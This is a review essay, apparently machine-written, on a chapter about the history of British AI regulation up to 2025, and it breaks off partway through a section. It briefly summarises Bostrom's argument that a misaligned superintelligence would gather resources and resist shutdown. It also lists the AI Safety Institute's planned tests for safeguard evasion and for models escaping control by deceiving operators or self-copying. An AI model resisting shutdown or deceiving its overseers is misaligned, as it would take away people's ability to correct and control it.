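# "From Turing to Tomorrow": Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman on the history of UK AI policy

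## The chapter, its authors and British AI policy up to 2022

*From Turing to Tomorrow*, by Oliver Ritchie, Markus Anderljung and Tom Rachman, is a history of how British governments have approached the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI), followed by advice on what they should do next. It covers events up to June 2025. The authors wrote it for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research group, and posted it on 3 July 2025 as a preprint of a book chapter, before the publisher's editing or peer review. Springer published the book, *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, edited by Max Rangeley and Nicholas Fairfax, in 2026. The paper is the seventh chapter, between one on the European Union's AI Act and one on regulation in the United States.

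Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman describe Britain as less cautious about AI than the EU but readier than the US to act on its risks. In their account, British governments first oversaw AI with a light touch, then took the lead in international talks on its safety, and by 2025 were preparing a domestic AI law but had not yet produced it. The second half of the chapter covers eight policy areas, including copyright, deepfakes, software agents and unemployment. Its broadest proposal is a new regulator for companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which may have capabilities dangerous to the public.

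The authors are involved in the field they describe. Ritchie worked at the Treasury, where he led the team that briefed the Chancellor on the economics and science of Covid-19, according to his Future of Life Institute profile. He also advised ministers on tax reform and decarbonisation, according to his GovAI page. He later became UK policy lead at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and published an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models.

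For much of 2022 Anderljung was on secondment to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the British government, where he advised on the country's approach to AI regulation, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him for its podcast in 2023. Ministers settled the policy that he and his co-authors judge insufficient later in the chapter in 2022 as well. The chapter's acknowledgements do not mention the secondment. Anderljung is now GovAI's director of policy and research, and his GovAI profile also lists him as a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Rachman is a London author and journalist who was studying AI on a fellowship in early 2025, according to UnHerd's contributor page.

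### Use and development

The whole history is organised around a distinction between two kinds of regulation. Regulation at point of use sets rules on what people do with AI, which each sector's regulator applies, while regulation of development places duties on the companies that train and release frontier models, whatever anyone later does with them.

An employer might sift job applications with a program trained on the firm's past hiring. If the firm mostly hired men, the program may learn to mark women down. The Equality Act 2010 forbids the employer to discriminate, with or without software, and a court can apply it without a special rule on how to build such programs. By contrast, a company might train a general-purpose model without knowing whether the model could help a novice make a dangerous virus. No employer, bank or hospital is involved yet, so no sector's regulator has a reason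 to step in. A rule on development would require the company to test for that ability and guard against it before release.

Ritchie and colleagues think the second sort of rule is necessary because developers, unlike their customers, can change a model's training data or teach it to refuse harmful requests. Customers also usually know less about how the model works. As a further reason, Anderljung told 80,000 Hours that governments tend to write rules on particular uses anyway, while the risks of the newest and most capable systems are the least likely to get attention by default.

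The line between the two is not entirely clean, because British law has long restricted some parts of model training. According to the chapter, a company probably cannot copy copyrighted works in Britain to train a commercial model unless it has licences or fits a narrow exemption. That is a severe restriction on development, but the chapter's complaint is that British law did not require developers to find out how dangerous a model was.

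### From Turing to the first warnings

The chapter's title refers to Alan Turing, the mathematician and wartime codebreaker. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with the question "Can machines think?" and replaced it with a game in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. At the end, he wrote that "we can only see a short distance ahead", but that there was plenty in view that needed doing.

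In their conclusion, Ritchie and colleagues apply the first half of that sentence to lawmaking. They write that because nobody can see where AI is going, governments are strongly tempted to put off regulating until the direction is clearer. But AI is progressing so fast, they argue, that a government that waits too long may let serious harm happen first. The second half of Turing's sentence supports this argument better than the first. Turing himself was discussing a different question, which skills researchers should try to give machines first, and he suggested both chess and English.

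Britain's pedigree also includes Colossus, an electronic codebreaking computer designed by the Post Office engineer Tommy Flowers, which began work at Bletchley Park in 1944. Popular accounts often credit it to Turing, but his best-known machine there was the Bombe. Colossus matters to AI policy mainly as a symbol, since it helped make Bletchley Park the obvious place for the AI summit of November 2023.

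Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with the aim of building general intelligence, and Google bought it in 2014. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman date British concern about catastrophic risk from around 2012 and trace it to the progress of companies like DeepMind. That is a little early for DeepMind, whose first widely noticed result, a program that learned to play Atari video games from the screen, appeared in December 2013. The date better fits the founding of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, which a philosopher, an astronomer and a software entrepreneur set up in 2012 with AI among its first subjects.

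The best-known warnings came two years later. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a machine far more capable than people would have reason to gather resources and to stop anyone from switching it off if its goal differed even slightly from the one its makers intended. Its makers would therefore have to work out how to control it before they built it. That December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race".

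### Why Parliament looked elsewhere

Neither warning had much effect on policy. In October 2016, seven months after a DeepMind program beat one of the world's best Go players, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published its report *Robotics and artificial intelligence*. The committee concentrated on questions that existing systems already raised: whether automated decisions could be explained, whether training data reflected old prejudices, and who would pay when a driverless car crashed. It thought it too soon for rules covering the whole field and asked instead for a standing commission on AI at the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science, to study the social, ethical and legal questions.

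The committee's questions were the right ones for the AI in use in 2016, which consisted of programs for single tasks, such as recommending videos or recognising faces. A program of that kind can do harm only in the job it does, so it makes sense for the regulator of that job to supervise it. The case for regulating development depends on models that can do many things their makers did not specifically plan, and in 2016 hardly anyone outside the research laboratories expected those soon.

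Theresa May's ministers were thinking about growth. Their Industrial Strategy, published in November 2017, made AI and data the first of four "Grand Challenges" in which Britain could lead the world. Elizabeth Seger's *UK AI Strategy Beyond 2024* (2024), a briefing for a meeting held by GovAI and the think tank Demos, lists what the strategy offered: help in attracting and keeping skilled researchers, an AI Council to promote adoption, international leadership on safe and ethical AI, and "sandboxes", in which firms try out products under a regulator's supervision with less risk of penalty. The strategy also announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which ministers called the first of its kind in the world. The centre could study problems and recommend remedies, but it could not make or enforce rules.

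The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones, examined extreme risk in the most depth and argued against worrying about it. *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* (April 2018) judged that many hopes and fears about AI, including those about superintelligent machines, were out of proportion to reality, and that the real risks were more mundane. It also advised against a general law on AI and considered existing regulators best placed to deal with their own sectors. A cross-party committee had therefore outlined the pro-innovation approach four years before the Conservatives published a policy paper under that name. The chapter attributes the policy to a run of Conservative prime ministers, which somewhat underplays how widely Parliament shared it.

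In the same report, the peers proposed that the government hold a global summit in London by the end of 2019, where governments, companies and academics would agree a common framework for the ethical development of AI. No such summit took place. Ritchie and colleagues note that the heads of three leading AI companies revived the idea of a British-led summit with Rishi Sunak in 2023. By then the summit's subject was the danger that the Lords had played down.

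Meanwhile, ministers did want to legislate on social media. Their Online Harms White Paper of April 2019 led to the Online Safety Act 2023, which the communications regulator Ofcom enforces. So the government of those years was not opposed in principle to regulating technology companies, and it acted where the public could already see the harm.

### How far Europe differed

In 2018 the European Commission's AI policy looked much like Britain's. The Commission also wanted investment and skills, and it appointed a group of experts to write ethical guidelines. The two policies diverged with the Commission's white paper of February 2020 and its draft AI Act of April 2021. The draft Act would have banned a few practices and set legal requirements for AI in "high-risk" roles, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit.

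Even so, the draft Act mainly regulated use. Most of its duties fell on the company that supplied a system, and some covered how that company built and tested it, but the system's intended purpose determined whether those duties applied. General-purpose models fitted this scheme badly because they have no single purpose, and the European Parliament did not vote for amendments on such systems until June 2023. The chapter's contrast between Europe, which regulates frontier development, and Britain, which does not, is therefore correct for 2024 but misleading if applied to 2021. The dispute then was over whether rules on use should be binding law across all sectors or guidance from each sector's regulator.

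### The strategy of 2021 and the instructions of 2022

Boris Johnson's government answered that question in two steps. The first was the National AI Strategy of September 2021, a ten-year plan with three aims. It sought to invest in the long-term needs of the field, spread the benefits of AI across all sectors and regions, and get its governance right. The third aim, as Seger quotes it, was to "encourage innovation, investment, and protect the public and our fundamental values". The strategy as a whole broadly followed that order of priority, placing innovation and investment ahead of protection.

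The strategy was more open on regulation than its reputation suggests. In it, the government acknowledged that under the sector-by-sector approach regulators might contradict each other, their remits might overlap, and some risks might fall between them. It set out three options: removing existing rules that held innovation back, keeping the sectoral approach but giving regulators more room to act, or adding AI-specific principles or rules that applied across every sector. It deferred the choice to a white paper due in early 2022. The government also said it took seriously a concern of Bostrom's, the long-term risk of "non-aligned" artificial general intelligence, meaning a system as able as a person in most fields whose goals do not match those of its makers. It asked the Office for AI, the unit in charge of the strategy, to coordinate an assessment of that risk. None of the three regulatory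 options, however, would have required developers to address it.

The government did not publish the white paper in early 2022. On 18 July, eleven days after Johnson announced his resignation, it published a shorter policy paper, *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI*. In it, ministers combined the second and third alternatives. Existing regulators, such as Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Financial Conduct Authority, would supervise AI within their own fields, guided by six shared principles. These covered safety, security, transparency, fairness, a named person or company responsible for each system, and a way for people to challenge a decision.

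The principles would have no legal force at first. Ministers would ask regulators to concentrate on real and identifiable risks rather than hypothetical ones, and to try guidance or voluntary measures before anything stricter. Ritchie and colleagues write in their abstract that the government "directed" regulators to take a light touch. That word is too strong, because ministers said only that they would ask, and the policy paper was open for comment until late September. Many of these regulators are independent by statute, and the policy paper gave ministers no new power over them, so a regulator could still choose to be strict or to ignore AI.

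The instruction to set hypothetical risks aside shaped the treatment of frontier AI more than any of the six principles did, because unobserved dangers from models not yet built are hypothetical by definition. The advice was sensible enough for a regulator of credit scoring, but it meant that, outside the Office for AI's assessment, no official body was responsible for the risks of future models.

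Aitken and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute, in *Common regulatory capacity for AI* (2022), found that regulators lacked AI expertise, coordinated poorly with one another and were short of resources. Ritchie and his co-authors rely on this finding when they call the government's ability to carry out its plan uncertain. A later example in their chapter illustrates the coordination problem: misleading political material made with AI during an election might fall to Ofcom, the Electoral Commission or neither. The policy paper acknowledged the difficulty and left open whether a new body was needed to oversee the whole system.

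The shortage had not ended by September 2024, when Helen Margetts, who had co-written the Turing study, helped to write the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024). In the Oxford Internet Institute's announcement of that paper, she was still asking the government to give regulators the money and shared expertise to deal with AI. This objection was more damaging than any argument about superintelligence, because an approach that relies wholly on existing regulators works only as well as they do. Supporters of light-touch rules therefore had every reason to take it up.

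Politics slowed the work further. Liz Truss succeeded Johnson in September 2022 and lasted 49 days, too short to carry out any AI plan. Sunak took over in late October. When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, the government had still not published the white paper it had promised for the start of the year.

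## The 2023 white paper, the Bletchley Park summit and the AI Safety Institute

By early 2023 ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users and had grown faster than any earlier app. It could draft a letter, fix computer code or explain a tenancy agreement, so it fell partly within many regulators' remits, but no single regulator was responsible for it. Ministers had designed their 2022 policy for programs that each did a single job, but they kept it almost intact in the promised white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which they finally published on 29 March 2023.

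In the 2023 white paper, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked existing regulators to apply five principles within their own fields: safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. There had been six in 2022, when safety and security were separate principles.

The principles still had no legal force. Ministers expected to legislate "when parliamentary time allows" to make regulators have "due regard" to them, but said they would drop the idea if regulators managed well without it. The duty would have placed no new obligation on companies.

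Ministers illustrated the framework with an imaginary insurer that has delayed an AI product because it cannot work out which rules apply. The data protection, equality and financial regulators then issue joint guidance, which allows the insurer to go ahead. The framework suited companies like this insurer but did much less about the developers who trained the models behind their products.

The white paper made one real addition to the 2022 policy, a central government team that would keep a register of AI risks across the whole economy, including unlikely but severe ones such as "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence". The team would also propose remedies for risks that fell outside every regulator's remit. The team existed by September 2023, so some officials were responsible for monitoring the dangers of future models, though they had no power over the companies building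 them.

### The case for waiting

Systems like ChatGPT run on foundation models, which are trained on huge quantities of data and which developers or their customers can adapt to many tasks. The UK government admitted that such models were unlikely to fall within any single regulator's remit, and that a defect in a model could quickly spread to every product built on it. Ministers still judged specific action "premature", because it might stifle innovation, slow AI adoption and distort the British market.

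The government had good reasons to prefer guidance to legislation. Researchers disagreed about how foundation models worked, what they could do and how dangerous they were. It was also unclear who should be responsible when something went wrong. Making businesses liable for merely using a model might lead them to avoid AI altogether, and making developers liable for whatever strangers did with their models might discourage them from building any. Officials could also update guidance faster than Parliament could change an Act as they learned more. But in March 2023 they had no dependable way to learn more, because no law required developers to tell them what their models could do.

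In the same passage, ministers suggested a partial answer, which was that companies might have a legal duty to report models above a certain size, measured by training compute (the number of calculations used in training). Compute is easier to measure than data or talent. Such a duty would have regulated development, though very mildly. The government asked for views on using compute in this way but did not commit to it.

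The EU did adopt a compute threshold. Its negotiators added duties to the AI Act for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". A model is presumed to pose such risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a computer performs, unless its developer can show otherwise. Ten thousand chips, each doing a thousand trillion calculations a second, would reach that total in about twelve days if they never idled. Ritchie and colleagues note that only a handful of models were that large when the EU proposed the figure. Developers of models in this class have to test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The Act came into force in August 2024 and these duties followed a year later.

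Such a threshold exempts most AI companies, which addresses much of the British concern about harming innovation. But it goes out of date as developers find ways to build more capable models with the same amount of compute.

### The critics

Lord Clement-Jones, whose committee had advised in 2018 against a general AI law, called the white paper "toothless exhortation" and "a complete failure to regulate AI development where there is no regulator". This is consistent with his earlier advice, because existing regulators might cope with the uses of AI in their sectors while nobody oversees its development. Damian Collins, an MP from the governing Conservative Party, wanted companies to have to demonstrate that their systems were safe, rather than users having to prove they had been harmed.

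In *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, Roberts, Babuta and colleagues (2023) gave the sector-led approach more credit for its flexibility, citing national guidance for police on live facial recognition and the sandboxes the financial regulator had pioneered. They also pointed out that EU lawmakers already had to revise their draft Act because of large language models.

They mainly doubted whether a government that was weakening regulators elsewhere would strengthen them for AI. A data protection bill would have given ministers a say over the Information Commissioner's codes of practice. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had lost its promised statutory independence, and the Digital Markets Unit, created in 2021 to police the largest technology companies, still had no legal powers. Two of these examples look weaker in hindsight, since in May 2024 Parliament gave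 the unit its powers and the data protection bill lapsed.

Roberts and colleagues' arguments about general-purpose AI have held up better. They warned that if each regulator interpreted the principles differently, companies could look for "the regulatory path of least resistance", and even a well-funded central team would struggle to coordinate the response. They also expected friction with Scotland, whose government put more weight on ethics, and with the EU, whose product rules partly apply in Northern Ireland. They feared Britain would end up a "reluctant follower" in AI governance when it meant to lead.

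### From building models to testing them

Ministers announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in March 2023 and gave it £100 million on 24 April. Its original purpose was largely industrial. According to the UK government's press release that day, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the taskforce would build "sovereign" national capability and spend the money on infrastructure for foundation models and on buying AI for public services. The first public-service pilots were to start within six months. Safety featured mostly as a way to win public trust and so speed up adoption.

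Ritchie and colleagues link the change of direction that followed to a series of public warnings. In the Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023, signatories called for a pause, as well as new AI regulators, strict certification and rules on who is liable for harm. They included Elon Musk, the British computer scientist Stuart Russell and the London technology investor Ian Hogarth.

On 24 May Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They discussed risks ranging from disinformation to existential threats, and voluntary steps the companies might take, as the Inquirer's *UK to work with AI firms to ensure society benefits* (2023) reported. The three also argued that Britain could lead an international summit, an idea the Lords had suggested in 2018. Six days later all three signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit,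 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, the British pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google to speak freely, signed it too.

Sunak announced the summit in June and said he wanted Britain to be "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation". On 18 June he put Hogarth in charge of the taskforce. Hogarth had written that spring that people were "not powerless to slow down this race" towards general intelligence. He agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models. The government said in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* that safety research would be a key focus in the months before the summit, and ministers reported that AI companies had promised the taskforce "early or priority access" to their models.

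The taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September. Ministers explained in the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023) that the new name acknowledged its role in evaluating risk at the frontier. It now had an advisory board that included Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, and the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, but it kept its older jobs of strengthening British AI and finding uses for it in public services.

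On 2 November, the government turned the taskforce into the permanent AI Safety Institute (AISI), which a later government renamed. The institute kept the safety research and testing, while the taskforce's other work stayed in the technology department, according to Markson's (2023) Civil Service World article, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*. The taskforce had been set up little more than six months earlier to help Britain build and buy AI, but its work now was to examine models built mostly by American companies.

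The dates fit the chapter's explanation that warnings from scientists and company heads prompted Sunak to act. Money may also have mattered, because £100 million was too little to create a British rival to OpenAI but enough to give Britain the best-funded public safety institute in the world.

### Marking the homework

Sunak set out his reasoning at the Royal Society on 26 October (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). He said that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it, that they did not always understand what their models might become able to do, and that they were competing to build the best models fastest. "We should not rely on them marking their own homework," he said. He also said, "The UK's answer is not to rush to regulate," and asked how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand.

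Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman see a tension here, describing Sunak as wanting to regulate both the technology and its uses while holding back from immediate action. The passages they quote support a narrower reading, in which he wanted somebody other than the companies to check the models and meant the state to do it through AISI. On that reading the two remarks are consistent, because a government can reasonably start independent testing to prepare for a new law.

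In Oxford Sparks' *Expert Comment* (2023), Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute called the premise that nobody understood AI "overly bleak" and said it ignored years of research on how AI works and how to reduce its social and ethical risks. He was right about problems such as biased hiring software, which researchers had studied at length. But there was little public evidence in 2023 on the dangers that worried Sunak most, such as AI helping with biological weapons.

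The more serious difficulty was AISI's lack of power. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers gave it the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. It had three functions: to evaluate advanced systems, to carry out basic safety research, and to pass information between governments, companies, academics and the public. Its first evaluations would cover four areas:

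- whether a model could help someone commit cybercrime or make biological or chemical weapons;
- how models affect society, for example through bias or manipulation;
- how easily an attacker could get past a model's safeguards;
- whether a model could escape human control, for instance by deceiving its operators or copying itself.

AISI was not a regulator and took no responsibility for decisions to release a model. It would not certify any system as "safe", because tests might not reveal everything a model can do. It also depended on developers for access to their models. Companies at the Bletchley summit promised to let it test their models before release, and by February 2024 ministers reported that leading firms had pledged it "priority access". These promises were voluntary, and AISI could not require companies to submit their models or stop them from releasing one.

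Early reports were still good. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said he would once have thought a government testing body "highly likely to go extraordinarily wrong", but that AISI moved as fast as a start-up and ran large-scale tests as soon as his company gave it access. Clark had an interest in staying on good terms with the institute, and his praise for its competence does not show what would happen if a company refused access.

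The £100 million of public money that the chapter attributes to AISI was, strictly, the taskforce's initial funding. Ministers promised to match the taskforce's 2024–25 budget, without naming the sum, for AISI each year until the end of the decade, provided it could show that it still needed the money. AISI's researchers also received priority access to public supercomputers, including Isambard-AI in Bristol.

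### The summit at Bletchley Park

About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The hardest question beforehand was whether to invite China. Ritchie and colleagues report that Conservative hawks opposed an invitation, that Sunak's team thought any agreement would mean far less without China, and that nobody knew whether Beijing would accept. A Chinese delegation attended and endorsed the summit's main text.

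The signatories of that text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, from the most capable models. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed that developers of frontier AI had "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which included testing their systems. They also resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies in response, which might differ from country to country.

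The signatories took on no binding duties, and they agreed that countries should consider the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, which was Britain's own formula. The achievement was that the United States and China had both signed the same statement that frontier AI might cause a catastrophe.

The chapter refers to 27 countries at the summit and, elsewhere, to 29 signatories. The official list has 28 countries, including Britain, plus the European Union, for a total of 29 parties. The figure of 27 is correct only if it excludes Britain, the host. New Zealand joined in October 2024, bringing the total to 30.

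Sunak got China to sign the Declaration's account of AI risks but left it out of the agreement on joint testing, which had the most practical content. On the second day, ten countries and the EU met ten AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), they backed testing the next generation of models for dangers to national security and society, both before and after release. Governments planned to build up their own capacity to test and to share results where they safely could. The chapter mentions this plan but omits that it covered a much smaller group than the Declaration did.

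The countries also backed a "State of the Science" report on advanced AI, which the British government commissioned Bengio to lead. South Korea and France agreed to host the next summits. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that some participants suggested voluntary commitments would need a legal footing "in due course" and that, in some circumstances, governments should presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe. The participants put these ideas off to later summits.

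In an executive order timed to coincide with the summit, President Biden required developers of models more advanced than any that then existed to report their training runs and safety tests to the US government, while Britain was still asking companies for such information. Peter Kyle, Labour's technology spokesman, called Sunak an "inaction man" who had warned the public of grave dangers and then declined to legislate. Kyle demanded binding requirements on the companies.

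### Binding rules in principle

The government moved somewhat closer to its critics' position on 6 February 2024, in its reply to the white paper consultation, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024). Ministers now expected every country to want, "in time", mandatory rules on the design, development and deployment of the most capable general-purpose systems.

Ministers made an argument close to the one that Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman would make the following year. They imagined an accountancy firm that buys a recruitment tool from a British supplier, which built it on a foreign company's foundation model. Because the model learned from biased hiring records, the tool unfairly rejects a candidate. Equality law would usually hold the accountancy firm liable, even though the firm would be least able to find or correct the fault. Ten months earlier, the UK government had warned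 against putting too much responsibility on developers. It now wrote that developers of the most capable systems had the least clear legal responsibilities, while their products posed some of the greatest risks.

Future rules would apply to the few companies above a threshold based on both training compute and tests of dangerous abilities. But ministers set no date for legislating, and their conditions for doing so were demanding. They would have to find that existing safeguards were no longer adequate, that existing legal powers could not deal with the risks, and that they could not count on all the relevant companies to keep voluntary promises. They would also need to be confident that a law could reduce the risks significantly without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

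Legislating quickly carried risks, since a badly designed law might miss the real dangers and soon be obsolete. But the conditions for legislation required knowledge that the government could not be sure of obtaining. AISI was supposed to supply much of the evidence, but it saw only what companies chose to show it. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, also objected to delay on commercial grounds, arguing that businesses might hold back if they could not tell what rules were coming and that other countries would set the terms in the meantime.

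For the time being, ministers funded the existing system, giving regulators £10 million to build up their expertise in AI. They also asked some regulators to publish their plans for AI by the end of April.

Britain and South Korea held the second summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders of the ten countries and the EU that had joined the testing plan at Bletchley agreed the Seoul Declaration, which called for safety, innovation and inclusivity and for a wider network of safety institutes. China was not part of the leaders' session, although Ritchie and colleagues write that it "refrained from signing" the declaration. Chinese officials attended the ministers' session the next day but did not sign the statement agreed there. Bengio's group published an interim version of its scientific report in time for the summit.

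The chapter rightly treats the Frontier AI Safety Commitments as the summit's most important result. Sixteen companies signed, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Chinese start-up Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework setting out which risks from its models would be intolerable and how it would keep them below that level. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not do so. These promises were stronger than any the companies had made at Bletchley. But each company would set its own thresholds and judge whether it had crossed them, and no British law covered what would happen if it judged wrongly. On the second day of the summit, Sunak called a general election.

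## Labour's promise of binding rules and the renaming of the institute, 2024 to mid-2025

Sunak lost the election of 4 July 2024 to Keir Starmer's Labour Party, which had promised to legislate on AI, whereas the Conservatives had said only that a law might one day be needed. In the manifesto chapter *Kickstart economic growth*, Labour pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" and, in the same sentence, a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. The pledge immediately followed a plan for a Regulatory Innovation Office to speed up the approval of new technology. Labour did not explain what the companies would have to do.

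Peter Kyle had been more specific in opposition. At the end of the Bletchley summit, according to LBC's *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements* (2023), he promised to require companies to report to the government before training models above a certain capability level, and to run safety tests under independent oversight. The Morning Star's *Labour pledges to strictly regulate AI technology* adds a third requirement, strong information security. The reporting duty would have changed most, because officials would have known about a dangerous model before it was trained.

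By 12 June 2024, the day before Labour launched its manifesto, Kyle was asking for less. In *Labour promises to get tougher on AI safety*, Davies (2024) quotes him promising to put AISI on a "statutory footing" and to make frontier companies release their safety data. Kyle described this as legislating for standards "already in the voluntary code", which he did not want to disrupt. Davies does not record him repeating the demand for reports before training. Sixteen companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments three weeks earlier, so a law that only copied their promises would have mattered mainly for newcomers and for any signatory that changed its mind.

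### What the King read out

Charles III announced the new government's legislative plans on 17 July. Ritchie and colleagues write that the government said it would "establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. The wording in the UK government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024) is weaker: the government "will seek to establish the appropriate legislation".

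Those two missing words are not conclusive, since the King also said that ministers would "seek to" strengthen the border, and they had a bill ready for that. Better evidence is that the published text names the planned bill in square brackets after most of the measures that needed one, including a new football regulator, but names no bill after the sentence on AI. Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024) counted more than 35 bills in the programme, none of them on AI models. The law firm Osborne Clarke inferred that the legislation was not ready or that ministers wanted to consult further.

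Ritchie and colleagues write in their next sentence that Labour "did not fully commit" to a bill in that session of Parliament. They interpreted the speech correctly, although they trimmed the quotation that best supports their conclusion.

### Growth first

"From Turing to Tomorrow" first explains the missing bill by pointing to the economy. Labour's first "mission" was to achieve the highest sustained growth in the G7, and ministers saw AI as a way to do it. They also had little money. They had promised not to raise taxes on working people, and their own fiscal rules limited borrowing, which was becoming more expensive. A decade of efficiency drives had already produced the easy savings. The Tony Blair Institute's estimate that AI could save the public sector up to £40 billion a year was therefore attractive.

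This explains why ministers wanted AI in hospitals and schools better than it explains why they put off a frontier law. A hospital can buy software to read its scans whether or not OpenAI has a legal duty to test its next model. A better explanation for the delay, which Ritchie and colleagues offer only as a possibility, is that ministers feared losing investment from companies, mostly American, that could easily go elsewhere. They quote Kyle, by then technology secretary, saying that he was dealing with companies "outspending our entire British state when it comes to investment in innovation". He thought ministers should show some humility and use the statecraft they normally reserved for other countries.

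Kyle's remark shows deference but does not show that deference stopped a bill. A Guardian article of 7 June 2025 by Eleni Courea and Kiran Stacey provides stronger evidence. They reported that Labour had planned a short bill within months of taking office, which would have required companies to hand over their models to AISI for testing. According to the article, ministers held it back because they wanted to stay in step with the Trump administration and worried that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. The chapter cites the article only in its discussion of copyright, to support the expectation that ministers would return to that subject in a later AI bill.

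Another argument for a law was that it could help economic growth. Clear rules can help businesses plan, and a law might prevent a disaster that could turn the public against AI, as the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 turned Americans against nuclear power. But that comparison supports a British law only if Britain could have prevented an accident at a company based in California.

Meanwhile, ministers acted quickly on the parts of their programme that encouraged AI. The Regulatory Innovation Office opened in October 2024. It is a unit inside the technology department, though "From Turing to Tomorrow" calls it an agency. Its first areas were space, engineering biology, autonomous technology such as drones, and digital tools for healthcare, including AI. In all of them it dealt with regulation at the point of use, and it had no role in overseeing frontier developers.

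In January 2025 ministers removed Marcus Bokkerink as chair of the Competition and Markets Authority because they thought its plans for promoting growth were too weak. Doug Gurr, who had once run Amazon's British business, became interim chair. Ritchie and colleagues write that ministers replaced the chief executive, but Sarah Cardell stayed in that role. The mistake does not weaken the chapter's point, because the authority's new powers over the largest technology companies had come into force that same month.

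Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had led the preparations for Bletchley, wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan, also published that January. He made 50 recommendations, and the government fully accepted almost all of them. They included more computing infrastructure, a better-trained workforce, sandboxes for robots, drones and driverless vehicles, and continued support for AISI's testing. Introducing the plan, Starmer wrote that Britain did not need to follow the US or the EU and would "test AI long before we regulate".

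Sunak had said much the same at the Royal Society, but Labour had won an election on a promise of binding rules. Testing first is a reasonable way to write a better law, but it was harder to defend as a substitute for one, because AISI still needed the companies' permission to test anything and ministers had not given it the statutory footing Kyle had proposed.

### The refusal in Paris

Ritchie and colleagues argue that Labour nonetheless continued Sunak's international leadership on safety. Their example is a November 2024 conference in California on safety frameworks, which AISI organised with GovAI, the authors' employer. They leave out a much more prominent event three months later.

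France held the third AI summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Sixty countries, including China and India, signed its closing statement, which called for AI that was open, inclusive, ethical and safe. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported that Britain and the United States did not sign. The chapter's only comment on the statement is that China signed it after not joining the Seoul declaration.

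The government told the BBC that it agreed with much of the text but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little on the challenge AI posed to national security. That July, the minister Twycross (2025) gave the same reasons in reply to a peer's question and added that Britain had signed the summit's agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity. Downing Street denied that it had followed Washington. In LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*, a spokesman said that the text "did not reflect the UK's policy positions on opportunity and security".

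The Law Gazette concluded that Britain and the US had refused to sign the statement "apparently for contrary reasons". JD Vance, the US vice-president, warned the summit against too much regulation, while the British complained that the statement covered security too little. A government that wanted the summits to return to catastrophic risk could have had good reason to dislike a text about digital divides and energy use.

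Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies AI's effects on society, was unconvinced and told the BBC it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade body, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners.

Whatever the motive, the refusal weakens the chapter's account of British leadership. At Bletchley, Sunak had persuaded the US and China to sign the same text. Fifteen months later, China signed a text with France and dozens of other countries, but Britain and the US did not. Britain still had AISI, whose technical reputation did not depend on summit statements, but it was no longer bringing the major powers together, a change the chapter does not mention.

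### From safety to security

Three days after the Paris summit ended, Kyle told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ritchie and colleagues suggest he may have wanted to match the language of American allies, and they write that the institute's "fundamental objectives remained unchanged".

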